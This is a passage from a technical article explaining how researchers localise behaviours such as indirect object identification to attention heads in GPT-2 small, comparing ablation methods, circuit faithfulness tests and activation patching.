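# Localising behaviour in GPT-2's middle attention layers: mean ablation, activation patching, joint ablation and path patching

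## GPT-2's attention layers and what it means to localise a behaviour

Localisation is the search for the parts of a trained neural network that a particular behaviour depends on. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal computations. A typical claim is that a language model completes a certain kind of sentence correctly because of a few components in its middle layers, and that the rest of the network contributes little. Researchers test such claims by altering a component's output while the model runs and measuring how the prediction changes.

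Much of this work uses GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues described four sizes in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and a width of 768, so it represents each token (a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257) as a vector of 768 numbers. OpenAI originally miscounted its parameters as 117 million in the paper and later corrected the figure to 124 million. Each layer has an attention layer with 12 heads, for a total of 144 across the model, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, and head 7.9 means head 9 of layer 7. The "middle layers" are roughly layers 4 to 8.

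### The residual stream and the heads

At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Each attention layer and each MLP takes the current vector as input ("reads" it, in the field's shorthand) and adds its own output back in ("writes" to it). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that the stream does no processing of its own. At the end it is simply a sum:

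final stream = embeddings + attention output 0 + MLP output 0 + … + attention output 11 + MLP output 11

A normalisation step rescales this vector, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials.

Only attention heads move information from one position to another. From the stream at each position, a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, called the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, and an output matrix converts the average into a vector of width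 768, which is added to the stream. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are separable. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add, so an experimenter can replace one head's output without changing the outputs of the other eleven.

Suppose head 7.9 writes a vector to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt. Because the stream is a sum, the vector can reach the unembedding unchanged and shift the logits directly. But every later layer also takes it as input. If the vector affects the queries or keys of a head in layer 9, it changes where that head attends; if it affects the values, it changes what that head moves. MLPs can transform it too. Nine blocks come after the attention layer of layer 7 (its own MLP, then an attention layer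 and an MLP in each of layers 8 to 11). A route to the output can pass through or skip each block, so there are 2⁹ = 512 routes, even without distinguishing individual heads.

Even the direct route depends partly on other components, because the final normalisation divides by the size of the whole stream. Later components can also cancel what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that do this, apparently to free space in the stream.

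### A task with a known right answer

The most studied behaviour of GPT-2 small is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, so the correct answer is the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such prompts from 15 templates and 100 single-token English first names, with the first two names in either order. GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

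An experiment usually needs a second prompt for comparison. The example above is the clean prompt. A matched corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which differs from the clean prompt in one token and has "John" as its right answer. Wang and colleagues made a larger edit, using three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which has no right answer. The choice of edit matters because an intervention can only trace information that differs between the two prompts.

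The standard measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The scores below are made up for illustration.

| Run (invented scores) | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11.5 | 15.0 | −3.5 |
| Clean prompt, one head's output altered | 13.2 | 12.5 | 0.7 |

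A logit difference is the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John" at 3.5 and about twice as probable at 0.7. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) rescales the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. On that scale, the altered run scores (0.7 + 3.5) / 7.0 = 0.6. GPT-2 small's actual average logit difference on the clean prompts of Wang and colleagues was 3.56.

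### Why the metrics disagree

Two other common metrics are the probability of the right name and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence compares the clean run's next-token distribution P with another run's distribution Q by summing P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive when they differ, whether the probability of the right name rises or falls.

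If a head raised the logit of every name equally, altering it would lower the probability of "Mary" and change the KL divergence, but would not change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda count this in favour of the logit difference, since such a head helps the model produce a name but plays no part in choosing between the two. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, because many continuations other than "Mary" or "John" also fit the sentence.

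Probability is also nonlinear in the logits, so the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component which adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. For example, a token at 0.2% rises to about 1.5%, while a token at 50% rises to 88%.

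When a probability is near zero, the distortion can hide a component altogether. Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on corrupted IOI prompts, restored the clean output of one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Head 11.10 works against the correct name, so restoring it should make that name less likely. But the name's probability in the corrupted run was already 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. The head's measured effect of −0.022 was too small to count as a detection, but they did detect the head when they used logit difference or KL divergence.

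The logit difference can make damage to the model look like a partial recovery of "Mary". In a corrupted run "John" has the higher logit, so an intervention that merely flattens the model's logits will raise the difference towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also recommend computing several metrics and, based on their experience with the technique, trust the logit difference most when the metrics conflict.

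### What a localisation claim asserts

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. Each claim is that a certain set of routes from input to output is important and all the others are unimportant. To test it, they feed the supposedly unimportant routes values from a different input. If the claim is right, the output should not change. The average change is the "average unexplained effect", and dividing it by the effect of changing the entire input gives the share of the effect that the claim leaves unexplained.

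The behaviour is defined on a particular dataset, so a claim to have localised it may not hold for other text. For example, a set of heads that accounts for IOI sentences from 15 templates may not account for sentences with the same grammar in a novel.

A full localisation claim has three parts, and they can come apart:

- The named components matter: interfering with them damages the behaviour.
- They suffice: the behaviour survives when they alone work normally and everything else carries no useful information.
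- The other components do not matter: interfering with them changes nothing, even when some of the named components are out of action.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that necessity and sufficiency are different properties. In one, component C fires only when A and B both supply the right signal, so A and B are each necessary but neither is sufficient. In the other, either signal is enough for C, so A and B are each sufficient. Removing just one of them does no damage, so a test that removes one component at a time would miss both.

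The third part is the hardest to establish. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task. A researcher who has found one circuit can show that it suffices, but a claim that names only that circuit misses the other. The error only shows when the researcher disables the named circuit and the behaviour continues. Opposing components cause a similar problem. If a claim leaves out some heads that help and some that hurt, neutralising them all together may leave the score unchanged even though each one matters.

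Whether a set of heads suffices also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads for IOI and tested them by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, copied from another prompt, carry the answer over while the rest of the model runs as usual. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small, and the smallest set that met their threshold had three heads. The two results are compatible because a few heads can be enough to switch the answer while relying on many others to produce it.

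He and colleagues ran the same search on five models that share GPT-2 small's architecture and differ from one another only in their training seed. Each of the five needed two heads, while GPT-2 small needed three, though all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. A localisation claim is therefore about one trained network, because neither architecture nor accuracy determines which heads a model needs.

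### Total, direct and indirect effects

A simple diagram has three nodes: the prompt, the output of one head, and the logit difference. One arrow runs from the prompt to the head, and another from the head to the logit difference. A third runs directly from the prompt to the logit difference and represents every route that bypasses the head. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in language models, applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions to this diagram. The invented scores from above give the following results under those definitions.

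The total effect is the change in logit difference when the whole prompt changes from clean to corrupted. The logit difference goes from 3.5 to −3.5, so the total effect is −7.0. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays clean and only the head's output is replaced with its output on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is then 0.7 (the last row of the table), so the indirect effect is −2.8. The direct effect is the change when the prompt is corrupted but the head keeps its clean output. If the logit difference is then −1.0, the direct effect is −4.5. The indirect and direct effects would then sum to −7.3, which differs from the total effect of −7.0. They are only guaranteed to sum to the total effect when the head's contribution does not depend on what the other routes carry, and in a network with many non-linear steps it usually does depend on them.

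The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" change meaning when the head itself is the starting point, which causes a good deal of confusion. Wang and colleagues study how a head affects the logits, with later heads as the intermediate node. Their "direct effect" is the influence that reaches the logits without passing through another attention head, though it may pass through MLPs. Their "indirect effect" is the influence that passes through later heads. The −2.8 above is therefore both the indirect effect of the prompt through the head and the total effect of the change in the head. A middle-layer head can have a large total effect and almost no direct effect if it acts mainly through later heads.

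### Why attention maps and probes do not settle the matter

An attention map displays a head's attention pattern, which is not enough to establish that the head is important. The map covers only the query and key half of the head, so it doesn't show what the head writes. Wang and colleagues found heads that attend to the names in the same way but write in opposite directions, some raising the logit of the name they attend to and others lowering it. The map also doesn't show whether any later layer uses what the head wrote.

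A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover some piece of information, such as the subject's name, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. But Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A probe on layer 8 could therefore recover a name that layer 0 wrote, even if nothing from layer 8 onwards used it. Maps and probes are good sources of hypotheses, but a localisation claim is about what would happen if a component behaved differently, so testing it requires changing the component.

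### Why researchers still use GPT-2

GPT-2 small is tiny and dated by the standards of 2026. Researchers still use it partly because it is small enough for exhaustive experiments, such as the search through 16,384 subsets, and partly because they can compare their results with earlier work. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) evaluates methods for finding circuits on three GPT-2 small tasks, each with a published reference circuit: IOI, completing acronyms, and "greater-than", in which the model must continue a span of years with a later year. *MechRL* (2026) trains a single reinforcement-learning policy to find circuits for twelve behaviours of the same model. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) starts from the known IOI and greater-than circuits and compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with six layers.

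A reference circuit is not ground truth, though. Wang and colleagues report that their IOI circuit failed their most demanding test for missing components. This is a reason to include networks whose mechanism is known by construction, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* does with a set of compiled transformers. Results from GPT-2 small also may not carry over to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the logits, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

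## Evidence from mean ablation

The most direct way to test whether a head matters is to remove its contribution and see whether the model still answers correctly. Mean ablation removes only the part that varies with the prompt, by replacing the head's output with its average over a chosen set of prompts, the reference distribution. Deleting the output entirely would also remove any part of the output that is the same on every prompt, which the later layers adapted to during training.

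### The procedure

To mean-ablate head 7.9 on the IOI task, a researcher would:

1. Choose the reference distribution, for example a few hundred sentences with the same grammar as the test prompts but with three unrelated names.
2. Run the model on each of these sentences and record the head's output at every token position.
3. Average the recorded vectors, either separately for each position or over all positions together.
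4. Run the model on a test prompt with the average in place of the head's own output, and let all later layers recompute.
5. Subtract the normal logit difference from the new one, and average the result over many test prompts.

Let a(x, t) be the head's output at position t on prompt x, let r₁ to r_N be the reference prompts, and let LD be the logit difference. The replacement value μ(t) and the measured effect are then:

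μ(t) = [a(r₁, t) + … + a(r_N, t)] / N

effect = average over test prompts x of [LD(x, with μ(t) in place of a(x, t)) − LD(x)]

A negative effect means the head was helping. The later layers recompute after the ablation, so the result is the head's total effect, including any self-repair, which is a change in later components that partly offsets the ablation. A head can therefore make a real contribution and still show a small effect.

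Suppose a head's output at the last position consists of two numbers. The head adds the first number to the logit of every name. It also adds half of the second number to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts the same amount from the logit of "John". Without the head, the logits would be 11 for "Mary", 10 for "John" and 13 for "the". On four reference prompts, the head outputs (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 1) and (4, −1), which average to (4, 0). On the test prompt, it outputs (4, 3).

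| Head's contribution on the test prompt (invented) | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own output, (4, 3) | 16.5 | 12.5 | 13 | 4.0 |
| Mean of all four reference prompts, (4, 0) | 15 | 14 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Mean of the two prompts that favour "Mary", (4, 2) | 16 | 13 | 13 | 3.0 |
| Zero, (0, 0) | 11 | 10 | 13 | 1.0 |

Mean ablation over all four reference prompts lowers the logit difference by 3.0. Both names stay ahead of "the" because the average still contains the 4 that the head writes on every prompt. Averaging only the two prompts that favour "Mary" produces a replacement that also favours "Mary", so the same head seems to matter only a third as much.

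Zero ablation gives the same logit difference as the full average, but it pushes both names below "the". It therefore lowers the probability of "Mary" far more than mean ablation does. In a real network the logit difference can change too, because later layers also respond to the missing 4.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, expresses this by splitting a head's output into two terms:

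a(x, t) = μ(t) + δ(x, t)

Here δ(x, t) is this prompt's deviation from the average. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) therefore treats a large effect under zero ablation as evidence only that the model needs the head's output in some form.

### What the average keeps

The choice of reference prompts determines which information mean ablation removes. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over IOI prompts removes the identity of the repeated name but keeps the fact that a name repeats, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues averaged this way in an early version of their work, and ablating the heads that detect the repeated name had little effect, although those heads are part of the final circuit. They therefore switched to averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, where no name repeats.

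If mean ablating a head has no effect, the model does not need whatever distinguishes the head's output on the test prompts from its output on the reference prompts. The head may still supply something that both sets share. For example, the prompts with three unrelated names have the same grammar as the IOI prompts, so an average over them tests which heads help to choose between the two names, but not which heads establish that a name should come next. Testing that would require reference prompts in which the next word is usually not a name.

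Studies also differ in which activations they average. Wang and colleagues computed a separate average for each template and token position, because the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another, and averaging across templates would blur the grammatical information they wanted to keep. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup heads in GPT-2 small, instead pooled all positions of 96 prompts into one average per head. This removes any positional information in the head's output, along with everything else that differs between tokens.

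Averaging by position can fail when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt is long enough to have a twentieth token, the average at position 20 is the head's output on that prompt, so substituting it there changes nothing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) handles this by using one shared average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

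Wang and colleagues decided against zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a built-in offset. They also found its results noisy. But the average is an imperfect replacement too, because the head may never produce it. In the invented example, the average is (4, 0), which the head does not produce on any of the four reference prompts.

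Resample ablation avoids this by inserting the head's output from another prompt, chosen at random. The inserted vector is realistic, but it carries information from that prompt, such as the wrong name.

Li and Janson describe the trade-off by distinguishing deletion, the loss of information about the current prompt, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Spoofing either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or produces a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and a single component that tells them apart. If the component's information is only deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, which reflects the importance of that information. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of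 the wrong label and the loss is infinite, which overstates that importance.

Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the constant that does the least damage. They measure damage as the KL divergence between the model's normal prediction and its prediction under ablation, and they search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond this minimum comes from spoofing. The mean would be the best constant if the rest of the network were linear and the loss were a squared error, but neither is true of a language model.

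One study compared six ablation methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task by ablating the 156 components of GPT-2 small (144 heads and 12 MLPs) one at a time. The point of comparison was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with unrelated names.

| Method | What replaces the output | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
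|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | output on a random IOI prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | average over prompts with unrelated names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | average over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | output on the same sentence with unrelated names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | the least damaging constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

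For the median component, mean ablation does about three times as much damage as replacing its output with the best constant, and zero ablation does about nine times as much. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect is unrelated to the information the component supplies. Mean ablation is better at ranking components by importance than at measuring how important each one is. Its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is 0.825, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

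The two kinds of mean give almost the same average loss. This does not necessarily contradict the experience of Wang and colleagues with their early reference distribution, because an average over 156 components, most of which have little to do with repeated names, can hide a large difference in a few heads. For counterfactual ablation, the loss is close to optimal for the median component but more than eight times the optimal loss on average, so a small number of components must account for most of the gap.

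Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation also has a drawback, because the best constant may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since they would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over on IOI when the usual heads fail, so the possibility is worth taking seriously. A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the model can do without the component's information, but not that it normally does.

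### When the methods point to different heads

A spare-time experiment from 2026 shows how much the choice can affect a single claim. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the residual stream as a combination of many features, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find which head activated this feature, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a repetition.

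| Head of layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation pointed to head 3 as the source of the feature, and the researcher drafted an account of this before trying mean ablation. Mean-ablating any one head did not reduce the feature substantially, and the largest change was an increase from ablating head 2. The two methods agreed on another feature, which ablating head 6 reduced by about 30% in both cases.

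The researcher attributes the disagreement to zero ablation, since no head outputs exact zeros during training. But the average came from the same sequences as the test, all of which contained a repetition, so it may have kept part of the signal that the feature responds to. Wang and colleagues made the same mistake in their early version. The researcher notes that the mean-ablation result would fit either many heads with small contributions or several heads that are each sufficient alone. The experiment covered one layer of one model and one size of autoencoder, and the researcher did not try resample ablation. The qualitative result held in three training runs, but the percentages come from a single run. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion, though its evidence about what head 3 does is weak.

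In other cases the choice of ablation method makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered performance by 40.6 points and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the dataset. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that a model uses when its examples show sums that are all one too high. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each prompt all returned the model to ordinary addition. Both papers ablated several heads whose combined effect was very large. The methods are more likely to give different results for individual heads with modest effects, and many claims about GPT-2's middle layers concern such heads.

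Where the code applies the ablation can matter even more than the replacement value. Each layer of GPT-2 small concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers, which the output matrix then mixes. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the mixing removes that head, but zeroing 64 numbers afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two versions on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

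The same study proposes choosing the important heads on one half of the data, then measuring them on the other half against 1,000 matched control sets. With the correct code, the five heads selected this way had a larger effect than the controls (p = 0.001). This check applies equally to mean ablation, and it matters because some head always ranks first, even if none does anything special.

### Ablating everything except the named heads

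Researchers can also ablate every head outside a proposed circuit and test whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues did this for their 26-head IOI circuit. They kept each head active only at the token positions where they thought it contributed, a total of 1.1% of all head-position pairs, and mean-ablated the rest. They did not ablate the MLPs, so the result concerns attention heads only.

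Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference on IOI prompts. F(C) is then the score when only the circuit's heads work normally. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit after the researcher has also ablated a set of heads K. Wang and colleagues use three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
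- **Completeness:** the two stay close when the researcher disables the same heads in both, so |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every head in the circuit makes a difference in at least some situation. For each head v there is a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v in addition to K changes the score noticeably.

Minimality includes the set K because a head with a substitute only shows its contribution once the substitute is out of action.

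In the faithfulness test, the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of 3.56. In the minimality test, every part of the circuit accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference in some situation. That is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues say that some heads contribute little.

Completeness is much harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole groups of heads with the same function, and the circuit passed both tests. Then they built subsets one step at a time, always choosing the addition that most increased the gap between circuit and model. They found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. C∖K and M∖K differ only in that the heads outside the circuit work normally in M∖K. Those heads can therefore change nearly the whole score once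 certain circuit heads are ablated, which contradicts any claim that the rest of the network does not matter.

A smaller "naive" circuit shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the correct name, among others. This circuit missed the model's score by only 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full circuit, even though it lacked heads they had shown to affect the answer. Tests on random subsets showed that it was incomplete, but under the step-by-step search both circuits did about equally badly.

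### How far the score depends on the test

The figure of 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues carried out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in different ways. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate a head's output everywhere or only as input to particular later components. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

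Their results on the IOI circuit moved in both directions:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads but not when they ablated individual connections.
- Scores rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. With ablation limited to the positions that the circuit leaves out, the median score was well over 100%.
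- Scores fell when they ablated at every token position and ignored the positions that the circuit specifies.
- The circuit did better on prompts where the first name in the sentence is the one that later repeats than on prompts where the second name repeats.
- Scores rose steadily with the number of reference prompts.

The result above 100% is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim, because Miller and colleagues consider that version of the test closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed. Such a score means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does. The circuit's match with the model in the original test was therefore partly due to the method.

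The number of reference prompts probably matters because an average over only a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names. Wang and colleagues had about seven reference prompts per template. If the outputs vary independently, the error in an average over seven prompts is typically 1/√7, or 38%, of the variation between single prompts, compared with 10% for 100 prompts. A small reference set therefore makes mean ablation behave a little like resample ablation.

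The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5 and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 3 = 83%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages gives (200% + 60%) / 2 = 130%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the other order. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but often fails to match it on a particular prompt. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

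Miller and colleagues argue that better technique would not remove all of this variation, because different ablations test for different tasks. Their example is a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known exactly because its weights were compiled from a program. At each position it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries nothing useful except the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and the program fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection appears irrelevant. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model. All three used resample ablation, and when Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that resample ablation implies, they recovered it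 perfectly.

For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if a researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher wants only the mechanism that picks the right name. This advice is sound for the task, but it doesn't address the side effects of inserting zeros, which appear to be large, based on Li and Janson's figures.

Li and Janson's work on circuits gives another reason to be careful with low scores. They searched automatically for better IOI circuits than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, they found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the manual one, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They take this as a sign that the manual circuit contains most of the right parts and that the other methods penalise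 it for spoofing by the heads outside it.

Later papers have confirmed that the sensitivity extends beyond IOI and GPT-2. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by inserting activations from corrupted prompts, then re-tested some of them with mean ablation on a task about completing Python documentation. Two circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that the choice of ablation matters more when a larger share of the network is ablated. This would make the reverse experiment especially sensitive to that choice, because it ablates almost everything at once.

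In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the range of inputs they were found on. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the inserted activations and that the circuits had not really specialised. Some researchers now routinely repeat their main experiments with a second ablation method. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation and re-runs its main tests with means over corrupted prompts.

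### A stricter test of the IOI circuit

Mean ablation of everything outside the circuit still lets the named heads influence one another by any route, including routes the researcher never proposed. *Causal scrubbing* is a more demanding method that also tests the proposed connections. It works backwards from the model's output, at each step replacing activations with ones from other inputs, chosen at random from those that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct. The amount of the behaviour that survives indicates how well the hypothesis explains it.

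A member of the team that found the IOI circuit later tested it with this method on 100 prompts. Everything outside the hypothesis received input from a sentence with the same template but different names. In the more lenient version, which let the MLPs carry information along every route in the circuit, the logit difference was 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 57 points between prompts. The stricter version kept only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, and the logit difference was 22% of the original, with a standard deviation of 64 points. Given this spread, the scrubbed model must have given the wrong name a higher logit on many prompts, but the standard error of each average is only about 6 points.

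The researcher gave two reasons for the gap between these results and the earlier 87%. Resampling does more damage than inserting averages. Scrubbing also cuts routes that the original test left open, so a head late in the circuit receives the correct output of an earlier head only through the connections in the hypothesis. The researcher still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of routes for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but concluded that many other routes matter too.

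Circuits often fall short of this standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained models with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to find, and validated the circuits with mean ablation. In early tests, even one of the two requirements of causal scrubbing was much harder to meet than mean ablation. For GPT-2 small, the 87% supports the claim that 26 heads can do most of the IOI task when the other heads contribute only their averages, but there is much weaker support for the claim that the 26 heads do it through the specific connections in the published diagram.

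## Evidence from activation patching

A head's output varies between prompts for many reasons, and mean ablation removes all of that variation. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output with the same component's output on a matched prompt, which changes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only in which name is repeated, patching can show which heads carry that information.

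### The procedure

To patch head 7.9 at the last position of an IOI prompt, a researcher would:

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on one of them, the source, and save the output of head 7.9 at the last position.
3. Run the model on the other, the destination, and overwrite the output of head 7.9 at the last position with the saved vector.
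4. Let all later layers recompute from the altered residual stream.
5. Compare the logit difference with those of the two unpatched runs.
6. Repeat for other heads and positions, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Patching a whole attention layer works the same way, except that the saved vector is the combined output of all 12 heads. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so patching each attention layer at each position separately takes 12 × 14 = 168 runs, and doing the same for each head takes 2,016. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then moving to individual heads.

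The usual score is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

In the invented example from earlier, the clean run had a logit difference of 3.5 and the corrupted run −3.5. Suppose inserting the clean output of head 7.9 into the corrupted run raises the logit difference to −1.4. The recovery score is then (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 2.1 / 7.0 = 0.3. "John" still has the higher logit, but the patch has closed 30% of the gap between the two runs. The score is negative if the patch lowers the logit difference below −3.5, and above 1 if the patch raises it above 3.5. If a corrupted output is patched into the clean run instead, a score of 1 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged.

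### Restoring and corrupting patches

A restoring patch puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component can carry the missing information by itself. A corrupting patch puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component's clean output is necessary for the model's behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Their two toy circuits from earlier show why. When C needs the right signal from both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted. The table gives the results for both circuits, in which only C connects to the output.

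| How C depends on A and B | Found by restoring patches | Found by corrupting patches |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | C | A, B and C |
| Needs either one | A, B and C | C |

Both arrangements occur in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one resembles the first, and a head with a backup resembles the second. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit. Which part they miss depends on how the components are connected, which they don't yet know.

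In a second toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Corrupting patches identify the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Restoring patches identify only the neuron.

The neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which every earlier component also worked normally, so it already contains the results of their computation. Restoring it brings those results into the corrupted run, even though the head in layer 0 still produces the wrong output there. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a successful restoring patch as evidence of a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry all the relevant information at some stage. A layer 8 head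 can have a high recovery score even if most of the computation happened in layers 0 to 7.

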